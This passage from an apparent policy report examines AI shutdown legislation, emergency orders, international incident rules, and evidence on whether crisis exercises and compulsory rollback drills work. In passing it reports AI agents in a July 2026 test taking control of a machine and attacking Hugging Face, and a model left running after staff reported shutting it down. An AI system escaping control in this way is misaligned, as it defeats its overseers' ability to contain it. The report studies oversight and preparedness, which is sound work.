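The June order gave vague grounds and set no clear conditions for ending it. The FRONTIER Act would have required Commerce to state both its grounds and those conditions. Commerce could also have limited the order to particular users or uses, such as cybersecurity, or to the period before a specified safeguard was in place.

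Developers could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until the secretary had issued a final one. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so a provisional order of that length would have ended before a judge could consider any other challenge. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would let a company petition the appeals court immediately.

The FRONTIER Act deals more fully with copies. An order would also cover any model made by modifying the named one, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not comply by suspending one version and running a closely related one. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not an unconnected person who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

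The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not use export controls for that purpose again, although it might still cite other grounds, such as diversion to a foreign military. The provision also conflicts with Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act. Another law could authorise a restriction because of such a risk only if it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders, and Lieu's bill does not. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, DHS could not order a shutdown for that reason.

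The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to hold exercises or keep a shutdown capability, but it offers ways to introduce both. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework that covers how they respond to serious incidents. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework, which could include a timed drill. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework, and a licensed verification organisation would also assess the largest developers at least every six months.

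The penalties would give developers a further reason to test. Violating an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Developers would get no 30-day allowance for technical defects, so one whose untested switch failed would risk a fine from the date the order required compliance.

The bill would also have handled the July attack better, because it would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred, with no general exception for tests. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, since Commerce would have had to show that the agents were about to cause a catastrophe.

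### What happens to the bills in January

At the end of November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Eleven AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

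The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both houses by then expires. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it has to go through committee again. Lieu's bill would have better prospects the second time, because Democrats will control the House and Lieu will chair their caucus. It would still need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

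The proposals may also change. On 1 December, Lieu described plans to release a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). It would set federal standards that states could strengthen. Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would also keep stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast, but had not released the text of a bill by the end of the month. If Lieu and Moran start again, they could easily add a drill requirement and narrow the exclusion for tests.

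### State laws on incident response

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The shutdown requirement was one of the bill's most controversial provisions, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contained a shutdown requirement. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed and that those closer to companies' existing practice had become law.

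SB 53, which took effect in California in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, so a company that promised annual shutdown drills in its framework would have to hold them. The law does not require that promise, and a cautious lawyer might advise against making it. OpenAI's framework does not commit the company to annual shutdown drills.

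Developers in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met another part of the definition, such as the one covering models that deceive their developers. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but neither it nor California's law lets state officials order a shutdown.

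Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits. An auditor could ask for evidence that a developer's incident plan works, but the developer's own framework would still determine much of what the auditor could check.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new risk disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cites the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind the bill targets. The bill does not list shutdown capability or drills among the subjects it reserves for the federal government. A state might therefore still be able to require a developer to hold a drill, but it would have difficulty requiring the developer to disclose the results.

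### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a power that US states lack. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, so it could not have used them in June or July.

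Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within 10, and other serious harm within 15. They also agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable. CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any US state law.

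A developer must be able to withdraw a model to meet these obligations, but neither the law nor the code requires it to measure how long a withdrawal takes or prove that one would reach every reseller. The Commission may also be slow to act, because it can hold a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting a recall and would need technical evidence that the model was dangerous. That evidence would be hard to get without a trusted testing body, which CEPA found to be missing.

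### Emergency planning in China and the United Kingdom

China deals with AI emergencies partly through its general system for handling disasters and cyberattacks. In February 2025, the government issued a revised national emergency plan that added risks from AI. China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure, such as energy and finance networks, to write emergency plans and hold regular drills. The State Council can also approve temporary restrictions on communications in particular areas. Separate rules for public generative AI services require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

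The duty to hold drills comes closest to requiring a rehearsal, but it concerns cybersecurity incidents. A power company could meet it by practising its response to a hacker, without ever rehearsing the loss of an AI model it relied on. The state's broad powers would also be of limited use against the many open-weight models that Chinese developers publish.

The British government has identified loss of control as a risk but has not said how it would respond. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control. He answered in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the science department's separate register of AI risks already included it. The National Risk Register, which informs emergency planning, classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge. That category suits gradual effects on jobs or public trust better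 than a model that officials must contain within hours.

Another question was about the mechanisms that coordinate preparation for loss of control across government. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the junior science minister Kanishka Narayan replied in March by describing the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue their operators' goals. He did not name a coordinating body, plan or exercise, or say who would phone a developer in an emergency at night. Such arrangements may exist that ministers prefer not to discuss.

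Narayan said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in a severe emergency, and they might be able to use it to order a model offline in Britain. They would still need an American developer's cooperation to shut down its model elsewhere.

### A US memorandum against vendors' off switches

On 5 June 2026, a week before the export-control order, President Trump signed a memorandum that conflicts with Lieu's approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though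 they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz trace this demand to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let its model be used for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The government's concern is understandable, because a vendor that objected to a military operation could otherwise turn off its tool partway through.

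The AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to keep the same ability that the memorandum tells agencies to take away. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, but it has no exemption for the military. If the bill became law, it would override the presidential memorandum. Companies would still have to work out what the law required for copies of their systems that the military runs on its own computers. Anthropic has said that it can neither see nor switch off such copies. It could argue that the duty to be able to stop them does not apply because it does not operate them.

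NSPM-11 requires military AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as allowing monitoring and corrective action. Nguyen takes this to mean that the government must be able to shut a system off as soon as it goes wrong. In practice, the military rather than the developer would then control shutdown.

That arrangement protects missions but could lengthen exposure time. If Anthropic discovered a hidden fault in a model, it could suspend public access in an evening, as it did in June. But it would have to persuade the Pentagon to act on the military's copies, and the Pentagon would have to judge the warning, choose a replacement and carry out the shutdown. Congress could exempt those copies from the AI Kill Switch Act on condition that agencies keep their own means of stopping them and test it regularly. NSPM-11 suggests that agencies and companies might jointly practice attacking AI systems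 to find weaknesses, but does not require anyone to rehearse a shutdown.

The FRONTIER Act avoids part of the conflict. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and an order can apply to only some users. The commerce secretary could therefore suspend public access to a model while leaving it available to the military. This would be reasonable if the danger came from criminals misusing the model, but much less safe if it came from the model's own behaviour.

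## Whether exercises predict or improve real responses

Neither of the bills before Congress would require a developer to rehearse a shutdown. A rehearsal is worth holding only if it helps predict the response to a real emergency or improves it. AI crisis exercises are too new to have a track record, so most of the evidence comes from fields that have held exercises for decades, such as military planning, disaster relief and public health.

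### What an exercise can and cannot show

Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy and negotiation, assessed simulation games in a 1996 book chapter, "What Can You Learn from a Game?". According to A Horse of Peas' *Parson* (2007), a blog post about the chapter, he found them unsuitable for most experiments because nobody can repeat a complex game often enough under controlled conditions. He also doubted that games could teach decision makers the essentials of a policy problem, since the designers would first have to understand those essentials better than the players. He thought games had been most useful for producing new ideas.

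*How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (Parson, 1996) describes a crisis game about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran. During the game, a military planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much jet fuel as anyone had thought, because households there cooked with kerosene, which aircraft can also burn. The planners could check the fuel supply afterwards, so the discovery was useful whether or not the game was realistic or repeated.

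A tabletop exercise about AI can reveal a missing plan, contact or legal power. If officials look for a cloud company's emergency number and their plan doesn't contain one, a single run is enough to establish the gap. Organisers still have to check what players tell them, because players may not fully understand the powers they have. In Crimson Contagion, a 2019 pandemic influenza exercise run by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), federal officials were unsure how they could use the Defense Production Act to relieve shortages, even though the legal power existed, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). A smooth exercise also doesn't prove that a plan is complete, since the players may never have reached the weak part.

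An exercise cannot show how likely a crisis is, because the designer has already decided that one will happen. Hurricane Pam, a 2004 exercise in Louisiana, seemed to predict Hurricane Katrina, which struck a year later, but the subjects of exercises at the time reflected the government's focus on terrorism more than the likelihood of each kind of crisis. PBS (2006) reported that a list of more than 200 homeland security exercises from 2004 included only two hurricane drills. Role-playing has sometimes predicted the outcome of a particular dispute better than experts' judgement did, but in those cases everyone already knew that the dispute existed and who was involved.

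A tabletop exercise also can't measure how long a shutdown would take. When a player announces that the model is offline, the facilitator moves on to the next scripted event, so players would probably never discover a forgotten copy like the one OpenAI found still running in July 2026.

### Sources of error and how to reduce them

The scenario largely determines what players discover. *Pandemic influenza preparedness and health systems challenges in Asia*, which examined six countries, found that most of the countries' exercises had concentrated on containing an outbreak early and neglected the later phases. Those exercises could not reveal weaknesses in the phases they left out. RAND's Robot Insurgency similarly stopped before players had to confirm that the AI agents were gone.

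Some designers have steered the result deliberately. Parson cites an account in which the organisers of Japanese naval war games rigged them before the Battle of Midway to persuade senior commanders to approve the operation. Organisers can guard against both problems by asking a sceptical outsider to review the scenario, testing the same plan against several scenarios, and writing down beforehand which conclusions the scenario makes almost inevitable. Parson also wants players to be free to challenge the scenario's premises.

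Most exercises involve only a few groups. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, the players' preferred response depended on who they thought was attacking. If those groups were a random sample of all the groups that might have played, and only 47 per cent of all groups would react that way, all four would still do so about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Four matching runs are therefore good evidence that a reaction isn't rare, but weak evidence that most groups would share it. For 20 matching runs to have the same 5 per cent chance, 86 per cent of all groups would have to react that way.

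Real exercise groups are not random samples either, because organisers invite people they know and busy officials decline. Parson adds that players who work together outside the exercise may withhold information or argue for whatever helps them in their real jobs. Organisers can reduce these problems by inviting the people who would be on duty in a crisis, including deputies and night staff, and by promising not to attribute remarks to anyone. They should also report who declined.

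Players' decisions have no real consequences. A minister who suspends a model in an exercise doesn't anger voters or bankrupt companies. Players also expect trouble, because they know the exercise is about dangerous AI. If they had received the alert that OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed in June 2026, they would probably have stopped the test. A designer can make the choice harder by hiding the real alert among false ones, or by having someone play a hospital that depends on the model, but an unannounced drill does this better.

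The organiser of an exercise usually writes the report on it. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, many of which did not make the researchers' role clear. Much of the advice in those studies came from the people who had developed the exercises. Other evaluations rely on participants' opinions. In *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, for example, more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that an exercise had left them better prepared. Outside observers would provide stronger evidence, particularly if they set their scoring criteria in advance and published what each group decided and when.

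Organisers rarely repeat an exercise while changing only one thing, and RAND did not do so with Robot Insurgency. A controlled comparison, such as one between groups that know the attacker's identity and groups that don't, would need more groups than most organisers can recruit. With four groups of each kind, if all four of one kind chose a shutdown and none of the other did, a split that extreme would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. A split of three against none would have about a 14 per cent probability, which is too high to rule out luck.

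Parson also warns that exercises are vivid, which makes people too confident in the lessons they draw. He concedes that people also over-learn from real crises, which are just as small a sample. His main remedy is a long, critical debriefing in which players and designers ask whether the problem was realistic, what other choices would have led to, and which lessons apply outside the game.

### Whether training improves performance

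Controlled studies suggest that people learn from disaster training. *Evaluating the effectiveness of disaster nursing programs based on Bloom's taxonomy* (Lee and Kim, 2026) combined 18 studies, eight of them randomised, and found an average effect of 1.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.48 to 1.77). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would score higher than about 87 per cent of untrained people, or 68 per cent at the bottom of the interval.

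This is a large effect, but it is weak evidence that exercises would help a government or an AI company manage a crisis better. Fourteen of the 18 studies involved nursing students, and the programmes included lectures and online courses as well as exercises. The researchers measured knowledge, attitudes and skills, not performance in a real disaster. Lee and Kim rated only two of the eight randomised studies as having a low risk of bias.

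*Preparing medical first responders for crises* (Baetzner, Wespi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 55 studies with similar limitations. Only 14 were randomised, while 35 tested a single group before and after training, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the training from that of taking the same test twice. Most relied on knowledge tests or participants' own assessments, which can be misleading. In Cowling's 2021 study of 26 trainee emergency medical technicians, which the review includes, a practical exercise raised the trainees' confidence and their opinion of their own knowledge, but not their scores on a knowledge test. An AI company that judged its drills by asking staff whether they felt ready could likewise overestimate how much they had learned.

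Much less research has examined how exercises affect real responses, which Chambers and colleagues call an underdeveloped area. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that countries in Asia, the Middle East and Africa that had exercised together believed the exercises had improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. But participants gave the exercises their lowest ratings for identifying key gaps, which is supposed to be one of the method's main strengths.

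The most detailed evidence comes from Manchester, where health services held two exercises in March 2017. The first, Elsa, was a tabletop exercise, and in the second, Socrates, staff carried out their roles in real time. Both tested a new plan for distributing large numbers of casualties among hospitals. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and the health services used the plan that night. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the attack.

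The 36 staff who had taken part in a recent exercise rated their own training at 3.61 on average, against 3.06 for the 50 who had not, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. But the two groups rated their performance almost equally (4.06 and 3.94), and about 90 per cent of each said they had been clear about their role. The exercises may have made people feel prepared without changing what they did. Or staff who had taken part may have helped their colleagues enough to remove any difference in performance. Interviewees described such help, but the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

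The interviews are more persuasive because staff described specific changes. One said the health services would not have followed the new plan that night without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. Another had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and believed this had saved lives. Between the exercise and the attack, staff had also fixed problems with the blood supply. These are still participants' own accounts, so Skryabina and colleagues overstate the evidence when they call it "strong" and "objective".

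Some 86 per cent of respondents who had attended Socrates said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 38 per cent for Elsa. This suggests that practising a task helps more than discussing it. However, only 13 respondents had attended Elsa, and it was aimed mainly at commanders, so the two groups may have had different needs. The timing was also unusually favourable, and one interviewee who had set up a control room almost automatically did not know whether they would have done so six months after the exercise.

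### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, officials spent five days in Baton Rouge planning for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam, and afterwards declared Louisiana better prepared for a major hurricane. According to AlabamaWX's *On This Date in 2004* (2017), the scenario had winds of 120 miles an hour, 20 inches of rain and a storm surge that flowed over the levees and flooded 80 per cent of New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded about the same share of the city in August 2005.

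The planners had anticipated the scale of the disaster but had not worked out much of the response. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that Senator Susan Collins, who led the Senate's inquiry, said the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had cut the exercise's funding. The states had wanted to rehearse an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees, but they simulated a weaker storm and left out the evacuation. The difference between a breached levee and an overtopped one matters because water keeps pouring through a breach after the surge has passed.

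Organisers also postponed a follow-up session until July 2005, a month before Katrina, and Collins said this had left officials without further planning documents when they needed them. PBS reports that a House inquiry found the government had not fully acted on the exercise's lessons. Two days before Katrina reached land, FEMA recognised that the storm could be worse than the exercise had projected, so officials had a warning but lacked finished plans and the means to carry them out.

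State and local officials nevertheless said that they had used ideas from the exercise and that those ideas had reduced the damage. That is plausible, and the poor overall response doesn't refute it, because nobody knows how the response would have gone without the exercise. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006) describes Hurricane Pam as a series of planning workshops. Beriwal's company was the main contractor, so Beriwal had an interest in defending the exercise, but the description is useful because workshops can produce a plan for evacuating a city without showing that the buses will arrive.

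### Crimson Contagion and Covid-19

HHS ran Crimson Contagion from 13 to 16 August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, a new influenza virus spread from China, and by the time officials declared a pandemic they expected 110 million Americans to become ill, according to HuffPost. This was a functional exercise, in which organisations practise coordinating in real time, so it tested more than a discussion would have.

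The report on the exercise identified several problems that became familiar during Covid-19:

- HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way of giving tasks to other departments.
- It did not have enough money, and would need more than $10 billion immediately.
- The country could not make enough masks, other protective equipment, medicines or vaccines, and would have to compete with other countries for imports.
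- HHS and FEMA kept information in separate systems and both sent briefings to the White House, which confused people about which was official.
- States did not know how to request supplies and questioned why the federal government turned some requests down.

HHS finished the report in January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case. No government could have built a mask industry in the five months after the exercise, but officials could have decided much more quickly who was in charge and how states should request supplies. HuffPost, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. The report's instructions restricted it to people who needed to know, and HHS released it publicly only in September 2020, after a freedom of information request.

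*Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* suggests that years of influenza exercises may have shaped officials' expectations and left countries less prepared for other viruses. None of the report's main findings concerned a fault in the government's own diagnostic test, yet the first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proved faulty in February 2020. A scenario that assumes the tests work can reveal a shortage of them, but finding a fault requires laboratory staff to use the kits.

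The report also shows what can happen when an organiser evaluates its own exercise. In its opening message, the official who had directed the exercise predicted that participants' commitment would save lives. HHS was frank about its weaknesses, but two of the most important were too little authority and too little money. Covid-19 suggests that HHS was largely right, but an outside evaluator might have looked harder at what the department could have fixed with the authority and money it already had.

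Other countries also identified problems without fixing them. Britain held three exercises between 2016 and 2018 that found gaps in its pandemic preparations, according to *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime*. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* analyses reports from 2016 to 2019 and finds that the main concerns in them, including weak coordination and poor infection control, were also among the main problems during Covid-19. Exercises had identified these weaknesses correctly, but fixing them requires someone with the authority, money and time to act on the findings.

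### Language models as players

Since human groups are expensive to assemble, organisers might use language models to play some or all of the roles. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a system that does this. Each AI player receives a written scenario and a role description and produces a plan. An AI moderator then combines the plans into an account of what happens next. In one test, Snow Globe completed a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute, while a small group of people would have needed 20 minutes or more.

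Fast simulations can practically be repeated under controlled conditions. Hogan and Brennen simulated a crisis between two fictional countries 20 times for each of three pairs of leaders. War broke out in one run when both leaders were doves, in four when one was a hawk, and in 14 when both were hawks. The pattern is clear but not very surprising, because Hogan and Brennen had instructed the hawks to pursue their goals even if that meant starting a war.

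Hogan and Brennen caution against relying on the raw probabilities. Four wars in 20 runs is compatible with an underlying rate of about 6 to 44 per cent. If the same proportion held over 2,000 runs, the range would narrow to roughly 18 to 22 per cent, but it would still describe only how one model behaves with one set of instructions. Extra runs don't correct a systematic difference between the model and real officials.

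Newer models would write better answers than the small laptop model Hogan and Brennen recommended, but better answers would not make them behave like a particular minister or a tired duty engineer. Organisers could test the resemblance by giving human groups the same scenario and comparing the decisions. Without that comparison, simulated runs are most useful for preparing an exercise. Organisers can use them to find confusing instructions or see which injects change the players' decisions, and then run the most informative versions in their few human sessions.

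Simulated players would not show whether a real contact list is out of date or build trust between the people on it. They also couldn't measure how long a shutdown takes, because the AI moderator makes up the result. But Snow Globe lets people and AI players take part together, which may be its most useful feature for crisis exercises. A duty officer could face the same decision many times with simulated colleagues, and each run would add a real person's decision to the evidence.

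## The case for and against compulsory drills

No law requires an AI developer to show, before an emergency, that it can take a deployed model out of service. The argument for such a duty has four premises:

1. A developer may have to contain a model at short notice.
2. Procedures that nobody has tested often fail.
3. Developers have too little reason to test theirs, or to publish the results.
4. Outsiders cannot judge whether a developer is ready unless it gives a demonstration.

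The premises about short notice and untested procedures would lead a sensible developer to hold drills voluntarily, so they don't justify compulsion on their own. The case for compulsion also depends on developers' incentives and on how much outsiders can see. It assumes that drills improve real responses, and the evidence for this from other fields is encouraging but thin.

### How well the premises hold up

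Events in 2026 partly support the premise about short notice. The June export-control order took effect as soon as Anthropic received it, and in July OpenAI's agents took full control of one of its machines about four hours after an alert. But officials set the timing in June, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the response to the flaw could have waited a few days. The July agents were running in a test and had no customers. Neither event shows that a few hours' delay in withdrawing a public model would have caused a disaster, so the premise rests partly on what more capable models might do. That is a reasonable basis for emergency planning, but how much to spend on it is open to debate. In their pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated a set of capabilities and judged that governments could not use most of them in time without preparing beforehand.

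OpenAI's shutdown of its research model is the best example of an untested procedure failing. Staff found a version still running six days after reporting that they had stopped all work on it. Anthropic's June shutdown is a counterexample, although the company had once promised to hold exercises and may have practised.

Perez (2026) made a broader count in *The Law of Stop*. Two language models classified about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that Perez kept. Many of these cases may have had no shutdown procedure, so the figure doesn't measure how often such procedures fail. Perez also looked at what was missing in cases where somebody could have stopped the system. For informational, economic and societal harms it was mostly legal or institutional authority, and for physical harms and AI agents it was mostly the technical means.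 A drill can expose missing technical means but can't supply legal authority, so the count supports drills mainly for agents.

Written plans are also most likely to overlook something when they deal with agents. An agent's program often runs on one company's servers and the model it calls on another's. As Perez points out, if the developer stops the model, instructions that the agent has already issued may still take effect. If the customer shuts down the program, someone can start it again elsewhere. A drill with a harmless agent would quickly show whether staff had thought of these problems.

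Perez also describes an accident unrelated to AI. In February 2026, a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston, and passengers went by for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. Testing the button would have found nothing wrong, which is a reason for AI drills to practice deciding to stop a model as well as test the mechanism for stopping it.

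Developers have some reason to practise rollbacks, because faulty updates annoy customers, but much less reason to practise a full suspension. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) observe in *AI Integrity*, a paper on secret tampering with models, that companies already work hard to keep their services available because outages cost them revenue. The same incentive discourages them from rehearsing an outage. Some make voluntary promises. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a passage from NVIDIA's framework about "regular safety drills". But companies can withdraw such promises, as Anthropic did.

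Companies have even less incentive to publish drill results. A company that reported taking 30 hours to roll back a model would give that figure to its competitors and anyone who later sued it, while most of the benefit would go to the public.

Unless a company demonstrates that it can contain a model, outsiders have to judge its written procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives NVIDIA 75 per cent for its incident procedures based on the text of its framework. The score shows that NVIDIA has described a sensible process, but not that the process works. An auditor could instead inspect the records of a real rollback, but those exist only if something has recently gone wrong, and a rollback in a company's own app is little evidence that it could contain a newer model that three cloud companies also sell.

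The argument therefore best supports a narrow requirement that developers demonstrate, in a timed test watched by an outsider, that they can withdraw a model they host. It gives much less support to compulsory tabletop exercises, because the outsider would still have to rely on what the company's staff said they would do.

### What researchers have proposed

Most proposals involve companies in exercises without requiring them to demonstrate anything. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommended regular drills to check that the US government's emergency arrangements would work in a real crisis. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) advised developers to write escalation protocols and test them in regular training exercises. They asked governments to consider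 making incident reports mandatory, but did not ask the same for exercises.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed exercises alongside legal powers in a September 2025 report, which TIME says made 34 proposals for a planned UK law on AI. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon, says the centre wanted regular tests of the country's readiness that included leading AI companies. It also wanted the government to have emergency powers to demand information from those companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. The report's author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, told TIME that officials in a crisis might pull levers and find "that they're not really attached to anything".

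Officials need both the power to restrict a model and practice in using it. Without the power, an exercise can show only that they would have to ask the developer for help. Officials who have the power but have never practised using it may not know whom to send an order to.

British politicians have since concentrated on emergency shutdown powers. Computer Weekly reports that the MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency, and ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* describes a similar proposal in the House of Lords. These powers would not apply to a model running on servers abroad. According to written evidence to the UK Parliament, the same bill did not sufficiently distinguish resilience that organisations have practised from resilience they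 have only documented.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, proposes that CISA lead regular tabletop exercises with companies and nonprofits in the United States. It also briefly suggests that the government could test AI companies' readiness much as regulators stress-test banks. This is more demanding, since a bank that does badly can face limits on what it pays shareholders, but the report doesn't specify what would happen to an AI company. For China, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes regular tabletop simulations involving AI companies, the firms that supply their computing power, and government agencies.

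Banerjee and Aarne set out the clearest plan for making drills compulsory. Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' infrastructure, and private security firms would try to plant hidden behaviour in models. The firms would work on isolated test systems, because corrupting a real training run could waste millions of dollars. One or two large companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the government could make participation mandatory for frontier developers that hold large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure.

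Banerjee and Aarne model their exercises on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US military networks and infrastructure. The team showed that the defences were inadequate, and the findings contributed to the creation of what later became US Cyber Command. It is a good example of an exercise that led to change, although exercises that led to nothing are less likely to be remembered. Banerjee and Aarne's exercises would test how well a company keeps attackers out, but not whether it could withdraw a model after attackers got in.

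*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) focuses more on what to measure. It proposes exercises, such as a simulated attempt by an insider to steal a model, with four measures: how long staff take to triage the problem, whether the people responsible adopt the remedy, how long the compromise lasts, and how good the disclosure is. The duration of the compromise is close to exposure time. Mehta applies these measures to systems that developers use internally and leaves released models for a later phase, but they would also suit a deployed model.

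None of these proposals would require a developer to withdraw a deployed model in a timed drill. Such a requirement could combine Banerjee and Aarne's gradual introduction with Mehta's measures. Microsoft already has part of the standard in its 2022 rules for AI products, which, according to Perez, require developers to describe their rollback plan and how long a rollback takes to reach every endpoint. An observer could check that figure by timing a drill.

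### Precedents in nuclear power and finance

US nuclear plants and large European financial firms already have to take part in exercises. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced its present approach after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. A 2025 executive order told the NRC to overhaul its rules, so the table gives the long-standing arrangements, which may change. The EU's DORA rules, which have applied since January 2025, require the European tests.

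| | US nuclear plants | EU financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every two years, with state and local authorities | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |
| Evaluator | The NRC for the company; FEMA for state and local authorities | A financial authority oversees the test; specialist testers carry it out |
| Use of real systems | Limited: operators use a simulator and the reactor keeps running | Yes: testers attack systems that are in use |
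| What staff know | The date, but not the scenario | Nothing, apart from a small control team |
| Consequence of a poor result | Corrections and sometimes a repeat; the NRC can shut the reactor if serious deficiencies remain after four months | A repair plan that supervisors can follow up; no pass or fail |

In a nuclear exercise, plant staff diagnose a simulated accident while county and state officials decide whether to tell residents to shelter or leave. Residents don't evacuate. Under the rules, staff have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once their instruments show that the plant has crossed a threshold, and another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. Organisers must vary the scenarios over an eight-year cycle and include an attack on the plant and an accident that releases little or no radiation, so that staff don't learn to expect the same emergency.

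An AI regulator could copy much of this, particularly the time limits and the separate assessments of company and government. A similar exercise before June 2026 might have shown that Commerce officials had no agreed procedure for judging a report like Amazon's.

AI drills would differ from nuclear exercises in several ways. A nuclear plant has neighbours, which makes it obvious which authorities should attend, whereas a model's users may be anywhere. Holding an exercise every two years suits a reactor that changes little over decades, but an AI developer may release several models between exercises. Nuclear exercises also concentrate on protecting people outside the plant, because engineers routinely test the reactor's shutdown equipment separately. AI developers have no equivalent routine that outsiders can check, so a rollback drill would resemble those equipment tests more than the public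 exercise.

The European tests, known as threat-led penetration tests, begin with research into which criminals or governments are likely to attack the firm. Testers then imitate those attackers for at least 12 weeks. Because the firm's security staff don't know about the test, it shows whether they notice an intruder. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the attack together. The firm must also get any technology supplier whose systems the test covers to cooperate, and firms that share a supplier can sometimes test it jointly. AI developers would need a similar rule for the cloud companies that resell their models.

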